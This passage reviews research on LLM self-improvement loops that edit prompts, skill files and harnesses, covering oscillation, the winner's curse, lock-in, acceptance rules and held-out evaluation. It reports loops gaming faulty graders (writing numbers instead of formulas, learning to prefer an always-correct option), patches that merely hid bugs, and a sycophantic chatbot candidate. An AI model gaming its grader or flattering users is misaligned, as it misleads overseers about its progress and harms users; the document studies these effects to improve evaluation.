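The clearest counts of oscillation come from loops that revise a text or a program. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write texts that had to meet exact requirements, such as a word count and a list of phrases to include. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation. The model then revised its latest draft, up to eight times.

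Of the 12,170 runs that failed, 11% ended in a repeating cycle of two to four drafts, and 56% ended with the same draft three times in a row. These figures include only exact repeats, so they miss runs in which the model alternates between two approaches in slightly different words. When Jiang and colleagues continued 144 of the failed runs up to round 32, only 12 succeeded.

The feedback was complete and correct, so these failures came from how the models used it. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to shorten a text and add too little when asked to lengthen one. The strongest models often needed several rounds to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were still failing most of the word-count tasks after one revision, but within eight revisions they met all the requirements in at least 99% of runs on average across the three types of task.

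Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied a case closer to the conflicting rules. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configuration files for cloud services, and a scanner reported which security checks failed. The models then had up to five rounds to repair the files. In 28.5% of 5,968 runs, at least one check passed, failed and passed again, or failed, passed and failed again. This happened most often with checks on access permissions. Agyekum and Santos suggest that the models were moving between versions that satisfied different sets of checks.

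The 28.5% figure needs to be read with caution because Agyekum and Santos found regressions, where a check goes from passing to failing, in only 13.8% of runs. Any check that oscillates must regress, so the two figures must use different counting rules. A check can also pass for one storage bucket and fail for another in the same file. When they counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the share of runs with a regression fell to 3.3%.

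Coding agents can also repeat themselves while fixing a single bug. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) examined 150 software issues that at least one of three tools, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had failed to fix. Some agents kept editing the same code, producing nearly identical patches with renamed variables or reordered conditions. Others abandoned their approach after one failure and jumped to an unrelated one, leaving fragments of incompatible fixes.

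About half of the issues that the two agent-based tools failed to resolve involved a problem in the cycle of testing and revising. That category also includes misread test results and broken test environments, so the figure doesn't measure how common repetitive editing was. On average, failed attempts took 3.5 times as many steps as successful ones, but some of that difference could reflect harder bugs.

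*There is less direct evidence that loops cycle when they edit instructions*. In Zhu and colleagues' AppWorld runs, accuracy on 57 validation tasks went up and down even though the best training score could never fall. They attribute this to the small number of tasks. In Melcer and colleagues' 100-step runs, training accuracy was about the same after ten passes through the data as after one, which could happen whether the prompt had settled or kept swapping rules. Zhu and colleagues also used SAGE on a live chatbot, and they say it is an open question whether such a loop eventually converges or oscillates. The citation-and-brevity swap is therefore a plausible mechanism, but nobody knows how often it happens in practice.

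### Smaller edits

Smaller edits may break fewer passing checks. In Agyekum and Santos's study, rounds that broke a passing check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds. In 79% of the rounds that broke something, the model had restructured the file by adding, removing or replacing whole blocks. This is a correlation, and edit size may not be the cause, since a file with more problems may need a larger rewrite and also have more checks to break.

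*Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) limits edits by having a model mark the parts of the prompt that need to change and then edit only those parts.

Smaller edits also make it easier to see what caused a change in the score. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a loop whose first two candidates each combined a plausible bug fix with a prompt rewrite. Both scored well below the 64.4% baseline. The model proposing the edits compared the two failures and identified the prompt rewrite as the common factor. Its next candidate left out the rewrite and scored 63.3%, much closer to the baseline.

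On a rugged objective, however, small edits can keep a loop stuck. No sequence of one-line improvements leads from the citation prompt to the 16-point version. A loop can add several related lines at once and then test the prompt with each one removed. The 16-point prompt drops to 11 without the priority clause and to 13 without the brevity rule, so it needs both lines.

### Keeping several versions

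A loop that keeps both the citation prompt and the brevity prompt can detect that they pass different tasks, which suggests merging them. But merging them without a priority clause produces the 11-point version, which is worse than either original prompt. The loop has to either add the priority clause during the merge or keep the weak merged prompt long enough to repair it.

The genetic algorithm in *SAGE* gives a model two prompts and a summary of each one's errors, then asks it for a new prompt with the strengths of both. That could produce a priority clause, but the algorithm's narrow win on AppWorld is weak evidence that combining prompts helps. ProTeGi also did slightly better when it kept four prompts than when it kept one.

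In a related field, *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) studies language models that search for better algorithms. Across six tasks and six models, the fitness landscapes were rugged, with many local peaks of similar height. Larger populations explored more widely.

Fontanari's simulations suggest that the versions also need to stay different. A group of agents searched an NK landscape, and at each step an agent either changed one part at random or copied a part from the group's current best version. On a landscape with one peak, five agents that copied whenever they could needed about a fiftieth of the work that independent agents did. On one with five peaks, frequent copying made medium-sized groups much slower, because the whole group could gather around a lower peak. On rugged landscapes, too much copying or too large a group could be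 worse than independent search. By the same logic, keeping four near-copies of the best prompt probably adds little.

### Restarting or bringing in a reviewer

A restart helps only if the loop can reach a better score from its new starting point. In the company-reports example, a loop that restarts with none of the three lines and makes one-line improvements will end at 13 again. If it starts from a random combination of the lines and always takes the best one-line improvement, it reaches 16 from five of the eight possible starting points. A real prompt has many more lines, so the chance of a good start could be much lower, and every restart requires another run.

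Jiang and colleagues tested a partial restart on runs that had begun to repeat drafts. They deleted the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and its feedback. On the word-count tasks, this raised the chance of a new draft by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 49 points for GLM-4 9B. But the final success rate rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 22%, and by 5 points for GLM, to 8%. With some other models and tasks, deleting the conversation made a new draft less likely. The experiment didn't test a full restart, which would also replace the draft.

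An outside reviewer may notice that an agent is stuck. Liu and colleagues added a second agent that reviewed the first one's plans and periodically checked its history for signs that it was stuck. The pair fixed 24 of 108 issues that the original agent had failed to fix. A single agent with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet fixed seven.

That is encouraging, but the comparison didn't include a plain second attempt by the original agent, which might have fixed some of the issues by luck. The reviewer's instructions also listed the types of failure that Liu and colleagues had found in the same set of issues. Many of the successes came from correcting misread test results or patches that only hid a bug, so they provide little evidence about repetitive editing.

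### Recording what the loop has tried

A list of earlier attempts could stop the citation-and-brevity loop after its first full swap. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) describes a loop in which the optimiser reads earlier diagnostic reports along with the current one to identify which failures persist and which edits didn't help.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a test in which some runs gave the optimiser a list of the examples that each edit had fixed or broken. An average of 3.1 examples per round changed between right and wrong in runs with the list, compared with 5.2 in runs without it. Smaller edits don't explain the difference. In the one round where both groups started from the same prompt, the optimiser changed about two sections of the prompt with the list and 1.6 without it. The test had only five runs per group, and less change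 doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

A record doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. In the *Meta-Harness* run, the model had already attributed two failures to the prompt rewrite, but a later candidate included another prompt edit and did badly.

On a rugged objective, a record can also lead the loop to rule out useful edits. "Adding the brevity rule lowered the score from 13 to 11" is true only of a prompt with the citation rule and no priority clause. If the list shortens this to "brevity rule: harmful", the loop may never try the combination that scores 16. Each entry therefore needs to include the version the loop edited, the edit and the result.

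## How much of a loop's recorded progress is luck?

Luck can affect the scores in a loop's record of edits and results. An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a set of 16 tasks may happen to suit one prompt better than another. A loop that keeps whichever version scored highest therefore tends to keep lucky versions and to record more progress than it made.

### The winner's curse

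Suppose a loop scores four equally good candidates on 16 tasks and picks the one with the highest score. Each candidate's score is right on average, but the highest score is too high on average, because the candidates' scores differ only by luck and the loop picks the luckiest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model how large the effect should be. Let $K$ candidates compete on $n$ tasks. Their true quality varies with standard deviation $s$, and $v$ is the per-task variance of the errors that separate one candidate from another. On average, the winner leads the mean of the candidates by

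$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa_K\sqrt{s^2 + v/n}, \qquad \text{real lead} = \kappa_K\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + v/n}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates.

This example uses $v = 0.05$, the value for two equally good candidates that get different results on one task in ten. If all four candidates are equally good, $s$ is 0 and the whole lead is luck. The lower row of the table shows candidates whose true quality varies by 5 points.

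| | Measured lead, 16 tasks | Real lead, 16 tasks | Measured lead, 256 tasks | Real lead, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good candidates | 5.8 points | 0 | 1.4 points | 0 |
| True quality varies by 5 points | 7.7 points | 3.4 points | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

A lead of 5.8 points is slightly less than one task out of 16, so a single lucky pass can decide the winner. Using 16 times as many tasks cuts the lead that comes from luck to a quarter of its size.

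Greedy acceptance further inflates a loop's recorded gain over the incumbent, because it keeps lucky scores and discards unlucky ones. Suppose a loop proposes one edit per round, every edit lowers true accuracy by 4 points, and the measured change has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. About 16% of the edits will look like improvements, with an average apparent gain of 2 points. After 25 rounds, each scored on fresh tasks, the loop will have accepted about four edits and recorded a gain of about 8 points, while its true accuracy will have fallen by about 16 points.

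Hu and Tang prove a general version of this. If every proposal is equally harmful and each round uses new tasks, accuracy drifts down while every accepted edit looks like a gain. Testing more candidates per round speeds up the decline because it is more likely that one looks better by luck, while using more tasks slows it.

### Inflation in real loops

Hu and Tang tested how often proposals do harm by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question", and produced four rewrites per round. In some runs, they also scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions to estimate its true effect.

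On TREC, most first rewrites helped. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Having a larger model write the rewrites made little difference.

The main experiment, which they planned in writing before the first run, measured inflation, meaning a version's score on the selection set minus its score on the held-out set. These are the average results of eight greedy loops in each setting, in percentage points:

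| | Real gain, 16 questions | Inflation, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Inflation, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The TREC loops with 16 questions still made a real gain of about 14 points, but on Banking77 the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A developer who saw only the selection scores would have thought the loops were working on both datasets.

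With 16 questions, the recorded gains from edits accepted in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the selection model's prediction of 9.0. For individual tasks and models, the prediction was sometimes several points off.

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, and many developers start with something better, so Hu and Tang also started loops from a competent instruction, using the newer Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 questions, the recorded gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the recorded gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

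GEPA, a prompt optimiser that keeps a pool of candidates, had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, its validation score implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this doesn't discredit them, but a developer shouldn't judge progress by the scores GEPA uses to choose a prompt.

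### Lock-in

Most loops reuse the same tasks every round, so the incumbent keeps the lucky score that got it accepted. The loop can then reject better candidates, a problem Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60% but it scored 70% on the selection set. A candidate with a true accuracy of 65% and average luck scores 65%, and the loop rejects it.

Lock-in matters less if later candidates benefit from the same luck as the incumbent. They are usually rewrites of the incumbent, so a quirk that helped it on those 16 tasks may help them too, in which case its lucky score doesn't make it harder to replace. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with lock-in, but Hu and Tang did not isolate it as the cause.

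Lock-in may even protect a loop when most edits are harmful. In one test on TREC, Hu and Tang drew 64 new questions every round, which prevents an old lucky score from carrying over. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 edits, compared with 16 without the new draws, but its average real gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. This evidence is weak because each version had only three runs, and the runs with new questions also produced fewer valid candidates per round.

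### Seven methods and 1,030 runs

Hu and Tang's loops edited short instructions for tasks that take one model call. Luck affects agents' scores more, because a long attempt at the same task can go well once and badly the next time. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, with 1,030 runs of seven methods on six models and more than two million test attempts. Four of the methods edit prompts, skill files or memories, and three edit harnesses. They hypothesise that loops stall because they can't recognise good edits, even though they can write them.

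Zeng and colleagues checked whether good edits exist by having a model write 100 skill files after studying ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They tested each file 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The agent passed 49.2% of attempts with a randomly chosen skill file and an estimated 61.8% with the best file for each task.

The winner's curse again explains most of that 12.6-point difference. When Zeng and colleagues applied the same calculation to simulated sets of 100 equally good skills, the apparent best reached 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills were really better, but this remainder is modest and depends on a statistical assumption about how much the skills can differ. Under one alternative assumption, it was 2.2 points and not clearly above chance.

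They also highlight one skill that passed 57.5% of attempts across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. But with 160 attempts per skill, luck alone could put the best of 100 equally good skills about that far above the average.

Next they tested whether a loop could pick out the better skills. They used another set of 100 skills and 11 tasks, gave each selector one or two attempts per skill on each task, and judged its choices by the skills' results in other attempts.

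| How the selector chose | Picked the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on one attempt | 49.7% |
| Selection rules from GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, two attempts | 48.6% |
| Model judges reading one transcript (three versions) | 45.4% to 49.0% |
| Coin flip | 50% |

This test is harsh because it compares skills one task at a time, and a single pass or fail on one task contains very little information. A loop normally adds up results across a whole selection set. The table shows that one or two attempts are nearly useless for comparing similar skills on one task, but it doesn't show that loops choose at random.

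Results from complete loops are stronger evidence. Zeng and colleagues examined GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, a method that edits a skill file, using eight runs of each method with each of two models. The loops scored every version on one attempt at each of 18 validation tasks, and these scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points by the end. When the researchers reran every saved version about eight times on the same tasks, the changes from start to end ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

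The tasks were the same both times, so the lost gains came from lucky attempts rather than from edits that suited only those tasks. Testing on a held-out set would reveal both problems, including the task-specific edits that rerunning the selection tasks can't detect.

Zeng and colleagues also describe what looks like lock-in. With one validation attempt per task, an ordinary candidate would sometimes score around 80%, later candidates couldn't beat it, and the loop stalled within four rounds. When they averaged 16 attempts per task instead, the mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%.

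### Comparing one method with another

Luck also affects which method looks best. Two runs of the same loop can end with artifacts of different quality, and the final test adds its own noise. If $\tau^2$ is the variance between runs and $\sigma^2$ the variance from testing, then detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ between two methods takes about

$$N = 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$$

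runs of each method. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% false-alarm rate.

In nine papers on these loops, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the papers gave error bars for its main results, and few averaged over more than one run. According to Zeng and colleagues, confirming a 3.4-point difference would take about 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, a set of Excel tasks, and about 23 on Terminal-Bench. With one run per method on Terminal-Bench, a researcher comparing four methods would pick the best one 33% of the time, versus 25% by guessing.

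### Large gains from faulty grading

Some reported gains are 10 to 40 points, far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on 12 benchmarks and found that most came from quirks in the grading.

On SpreadsheetBench, the grader released with one method read Excel formulas without calculating them, so it counted correct formulas as empty cells. Loops switched to writing plain numbers, and their scores rose by 29 to 38 points. On a multiple-choice maths benchmark, some questions had an option stating that another option was true but that something stronger could be proved. That option was the right answer in all 85 questions where it appeared, and the refined skill file included an instruction to prefer it.

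For each benchmark with a large enough gain, Zeng and colleagues added to the starting prompt only the rule that seemed most responsible for the gain. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, that single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. When they fixed the grading and rescored the original artifacts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

The researchers chose each rule after reading the finished artifacts, so the experiment doesn't show that the other instructions were useless. But it does show that the loops needed to learn little to get most of the reported gain.

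These gains weren't luck, so the usual checks for luck wouldn't rule them out. Writing numbers instead of formulas would raise the score again in a second run or on held-out tasks, as long as the same grader scored the work.

### Gains that held up

A few gains remained after the repairs, and Zeng and colleagues could usually identify the cause. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several articles, a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained because the refined prompts found more of the relevant articles. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark where they found no grading fault, better search strategies raised scores by 8 to 13 points.

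The largest surviving gain came from changing the agent's harness. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two methods raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points. The starting agent could remember only its last two steps, and the loops fixed that. One run that changed nothing else gained 29 points. A change that helps on nearly every task is easy to detect even with noisy scores, so it makes sense that loops find such changes more reliably than small improvements.

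A real improvement may still be a poor use of effort if trying again works better. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, three models averaged 68.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the original harness and 67.4% after harness evolution without access to the test results. The score rose to 72.3% when the model made five attempts with the original harness and chose one. In long games, however, revising the harness for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness and an equal budget, by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, and by 11% on a second set of games.

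### Eight rounds on a live chatbot

*SAGE* provides the best case for gradual progress from noisy rounds. Zhu and colleagues used its agents to improve the prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each of eight cycles, the agents analysed recent conversations and wrote new prompts, which clinical experts reviewed. The company then randomly assigned users to the current prompt or one of up to three candidates for about 48 hours.

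The score was next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day. The candidate with the largest increase became the new prompt, provided it wasn't less safe or more sycophantic (too ready to agree with or flatter the user). In one cycle no candidate beat the current prompt, so it stayed in place.

Compounding the seven winners' measured gains gives a 29.4% relative increase over the starting retention rate. But only two of the gains were statistically significant on their own, and each winner had been chosen for its high score.

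To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues used the results of all 19 candidates to estimate how much a typical candidate helped. They then pulled each winner's measured gain $y$ towards the average candidate's gain $m$:

$$\text{corrected gain} = m + \frac{d^2}{d^2 + e^2}\,(y - m).$$

$d$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and $e$ is the standard error of the winner's measurement. The noisier the measurement, the closer the corrected gain is to the average. Zhu and colleagues estimated $m$ at 1.02% and $d$ at 1.88%. The first winner had a measured gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00%, so its corrected gain is 1.63%.

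The corrected gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%. A separate simulation of the selection process gave 11.1%. The app's overall retention rose 13.7% over the same period, but the company was also changing other parts of the app.

The interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the estimates of $m$ and $d$ as exact. The corrected total depends heavily on $m$. If the average candidate had no effect and everything else stayed the same, the total would be about 7.7%. With only 19 noisy measurements, the estimate of 1.02% could easily be off by most of a percentage point.

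The company also kept no group of users on the original prompt throughout, because its policy was not to leave people on a prompt it believed was worse. Nobody therefore measured the total improvement directly. Retention most likely did rise, but probably by less than half the increase in the raw figures.

This loop was less vulnerable than the ones that drifted or stalled because each cycle compared the prompts again on newly assigned users, so an old lucky score couldn't block a better candidate. It also helped that the average candidate seems to have been a slight improvement, whereas most of Hu and Tang's later rewrites did harm.

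Higher retention may not have meant better mental health. In the fourth cycle, one candidate had an acceptable retention result, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt. The company excluded it. A loop guided by retention alone could have moved towards a chatbot that people return to because it flatters them.

### What a loop should report

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) checked the evidence in 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. In 60% of them, the researchers tested the final system on tasks that the loop hadn't used for selection. Only 22% reported such tests for two or more reruns of the whole loop.

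The evidence a developer needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The final version is better than the first | Scores for both on held-out tasks, with error bars and a grader that doesn't share the faults of the one that guided the loop |
| The loop kept improving over several rounds | A score for each round's incumbent on one fixed held-out set |
| The loop works reliably | At least two complete reruns from the same start, with the spread of results |
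| The loop is better than a simpler method | A comparison with repeated attempts that use the same budget |

The "held-out" tasks in Self-Harness wouldn't meet the first requirement, because they helped decide which edits survived.

Putting an unchanged version through the whole evaluation also helps, since any gain it shows must be noise. *Phantom Gains* (2026) used this kind of control for a loop that trains a model's weights. It identified seven measurement errors, each of which reversed a finding when the relevant control was missing.

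A basic held-out check can require few evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. For loops with 16 selection questions, this took a tenth as many evaluations as choosing the candidates. The loops' own scores overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average, and the check removed that bias.

But a single check was still typically off by 5.7 points, nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2. A developer would need a few hundred held-out questions to confirm a gain of a few points.

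## Which acceptance rules keep bad edits out?

A held-out check can show that a loop made less progress than its scores suggested, but by then the loop has already kept the bad edits. An acceptance rule has to reject them earlier, usually using only the selection set.

Greedy acceptance tests many candidates on the same few tasks. Suppose the incumbent and an equally good candidate get different results on eight tasks. The candidate comes out ahead 36% of the time by luck alone, so over 20 such rounds a greedy loop would accept about seven useless edits. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, where a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whichever results look significant.

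The obvious fixes have drawbacks. A larger selection set reduces the noise only slowly. The standard correction for multiple tests requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and over a long run it becomes so strict that it misses real gains. Drawing new tasks every round requires a steady supply of tasks with known answers.

### Counting only the disagreements

A loop can get more information from its existing tasks by running both the candidate and the incumbent on all of them and ignoring tasks that both pass or both fail. Each remaining task is a win if only the candidate passes and a loss if only the incumbent passes. If the two versions are equally good, each remaining task is equally likely to be a win or a loss.

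McNemar's exact test computes how often a fair coin would produce at least as many wins as the edit did. With five wins and three losses, the probability is 36%, so the result is weak evidence that the edit helped. With eight wins and no losses, it is 0.4%. Greedy acceptance would accept the edit in both cases.

PACE, the acceptance rule that ZayxShawn proposes, also compares wins with losses, but it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It works like a gambler betting on the candidate. Each candidate starts with a wealth of 1. The loop multiplies the wealth by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss, so after $W$ wins and $L$ losses it is

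$$E = 1.5^{W} \times 0.5^{L}.$$

The loop accepts the candidate as soon as $E$ reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first. Eight straight wins are enough, since seven bring $E$ to 17.1 and the eighth brings it to 25.6. One loss halves $E$ and raises the requirement to ten wins, and a second loss raises it to eleven.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bet is at best fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. The expected wealth therefore never rises above 1, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. That limit holds no matter how often the loop checks, whereas an ordinary 5% test loses its guarantee if the loop keeps checking and stops at the first good result. In return for this flexibility, PACE needs eight straight wins, while the exact test on a fixed set of tasks needs five.

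These are the verdicts for three edits to the expenses prompt, assuming that the useless one happened to gain a task by luck:

| Edit | Wins | Losses | Greedy | Exact test at 5% | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check your addition twice" | 1 | 0 | Accept | Reject (50%) | Reject (wealth 1.5) |
| "Open every file, whatever its format" | 6 | 2 | Accept | Reject (14%) | Reject (wealth 2.8) |
| "Open every CSV and Excel file" | 6 | 0 | Accept | Accept (1.6%) | Reject (wealth 11.4) |

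Both paired rules reject the edit that double-counts backup copies. But PACE also rejects the edit that fixes all six workbook folders and breaks nothing, because twenty folders produce too few disagreements for PACE to accept it.

More tasks would solve the problem for that edit, but not for every real improvement. Suppose two versions disagree on 20 tasks out of 100, and the candidate wins 12 and loses 8. The candidate gains four points, but the wealth ends at 0.51. With twice as many tasks and the same proportions, it ends at 0.26. When a candidate wins less than about 63% of the disagreements, betting half the wealth each time shrinks it in the long run, so extra tasks usually don't help. Smaller bets would eventually detect such gains, but only with many more tasks.

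### One candidate or the whole run

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could accept up to five of them on average. The limit assumes that the disagreements are like fair coin flips when a candidate is no better. Hu and Tang point out that a loop breaks this assumption if it picks the best of several candidates before testing or reuses the same tasks across rounds.

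ZayxShawn argues that PACE still works well in practice and tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate model proposed one prompt edit per round. The loop chose edits using 40 reused questions. ZayxShawn used 120 others only to measure whether each accepted edit had helped.

In a controlled test on grade-school maths, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. Greedy acceptance kept about three edits per run. Of those, 42% for the 1.5B model and 30% for the 3B model were false acceptances, meaning that they didn't raise accuracy on the 120 questions. Accuracy fell after 33% and 10% of them, respectively. In every run, PACE kept only the removal of the harmful instruction, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations.

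For the 1.5B model, the final gain was 57 points with both PACE and greedy acceptance. For the 3B model, the gain averaged 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy runs varied too much for five runs to establish a difference. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE on both models. So the benefit seems to come from requiring solid paired evidence, while PACE's betting seems mainly to reduce the number of evaluations.

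In another test, the models answered with some randomness and there was no large improvement to find. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. The 0.5B model lost 4.9 points on average over three runs. PACE accepted less than one edit per run, and accuracy stayed at its starting level.

The false-acceptance rates overstate the damage. Every accepted edit for the 3B model counted as false, yet accuracy ended where it began, so many of the edits probably did nothing except clutter the prompt. The 120 questions were also too few to reliably detect a real gain of a point or two.

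### The reply from whole runs

Hu and Tang compared acceptance rules on both single decisions and complete loops. For the single decisions, each loop proposed several rewrites per round, and each decision used newly drawn questions. These are the average changes in held-out accuracy per decision, in percentage points (the calibrated rule's average covers six settings, and the others cover seven):

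| Rule | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| Exact paired test at 5% | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| Calibrated rule | +0.28 | +0.66 |
| Perfect choice | +1.40 | +1.61 |

Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The calibrated rule uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how good a typical edit is. If edits change true accuracy by $\mu$ on average with standard deviation $s$, and the measurement has independent errors with standard deviation $e$, the rule accepts a candidate only if its measured gain is above

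$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

For example, if the average edit lowers accuracy by 3 points, $s$ is 5 points and $e$ is 10 points, a candidate needs a measured gain of more than 12 points. With four times as many tasks, $e$ drops to 5 points and the threshold drops to 3 points.

With 16 questions, every alternative beat greedy acceptance, but largely because it accepted fewer edits. The greedy rule accepted a candidate edit in 44% of decisions and the calibrated rule in 8%. Of the accepted edits, 58% were harmful under the greedy rule and 59% under the calibrated rule, so the calibrated rule was hardly any better at telling good edits from bad ones. With 128 questions, most of its advantage over greedy acceptance was gone.

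The advantage disappeared in complete runs that reused the same questions. Hu and Tang tested this in their planned study, with eight runs per rule in each of four settings. With 16 questions, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results make a large benefit unlikely.

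On TREC, the question-sorting task, the exact paired test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below with the 7B model. It accepted only three edits in 16 runs, while the greedy loops accepted 41. The loops started from a one-sentence instruction, so a strict rule often rejected a first rewrite that was a large improvement. On the bank-message task, where few rewrites help, rejecting everything was about as good as greedy acceptance.

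Lock-in may already make greedy loops reject many bad edits, which may also explain why stricter rules didn't help. The single-decision test couldn't show this effect because it used new questions every time.

The complete runs in the planned study did not include PACE. In earlier exploratory runs on TREC, Hu and Tang tried a related betting rule that adjusts the size of its bets. With 16 questions in the selection set, it accepted no edits in three runs, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 questions, it accepted three edits and gained 16.0 points, most of the 17.8 points that the greedy loops gained from 13 edits.

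Hu and Tang also did not replicate the loss of accuracy that ZayxShawn reported for greedy loops without real improvements. Their exploratory greedy loops lost 5.4 points on the bank messages, but the planned runs ended only 0.6 points below the start, and half of them lost nothing. The experiments weren't identical. ZayxShawn's clearest loss came from a 0.5B model that sampled its answers randomly, while Hu and Tang's smallest model had 1.5B parameters and didn't use random sampling. Greedy loops can lose accuracy, but it is less certain that they usually do.

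Hu and Tang therefore don't recommend any of these rules as a general remedy. They recommend reporting a held-out score with its standard error beside the score used for selection. Correcting the selection score from the loop's own records needs no extra evaluations and removes most of the average exaggeration, but with 16 questions the corrected score was still off by up to 8.5 points in individual settings. Even when a loop used 64 questions for selection, its uncorrected score was typically off by 9 points, a larger error than that of their 64-question held-out check.

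### A stricter gate for skill files

*SAGE* by Wang, Xia and colleagues (unrelated to Zhu and colleagues' prompt optimiser of the same name) gets much better results with a strict rule for deciding which edits to an agent's skill file to keep. The rule counts every task that an edit breaks, whereas Self-Harness only prevents the total on each split from falling.

A candidate with $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses must pass three checks. First, its weighted gain $w - \lambda\ell$ must be positive, where $\lambda \geq 1$ is the number of wins needed to offset one loss. Second, an exact test must show that it wins more than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the $w + \ell$ disagreements, or two-thirds when $\lambda = 2$. Third, the share of previously solved tasks that it breaks must stay below a cap.

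Wang and colleagues added the gate to SkillOpt, an existing skill optimiser, and compared it with SkillOpt's greedy rule on five benchmarks with four models. With the gate, accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved tasks in 19 of the 20 settings and the same share in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a set of advanced maths problems, that share fell from 36.5% to zero, and the final score rose from 34.2 to 48.8. Final scores were higher with the gate in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average.

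This is the best evidence for a strict rule, but the comparison doesn't include the unedited skill file. If SkillOpt's accepted edits did a lot of damage, a gate that rejected nearly everything would also do better than SkillOpt. The results have no error bars, and the test controls the error rate for each comparison separately, not across a run that reuses the same tasks. Still, the results are consistent enough to suggest that strict gates are worth trying where edits often break tasks the agent could already solve.

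### A guarantee for the whole run

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when a loop can count on an edit to help overall. Let $Z$ be the share of tasks that the incumbent fails, $G$ the candidate's gain on those tasks as a share of all tasks, and $D$ the average size of the change on solved tasks. Then

$$\text{overall gain} \ge G - (1-Z)\,D.$$

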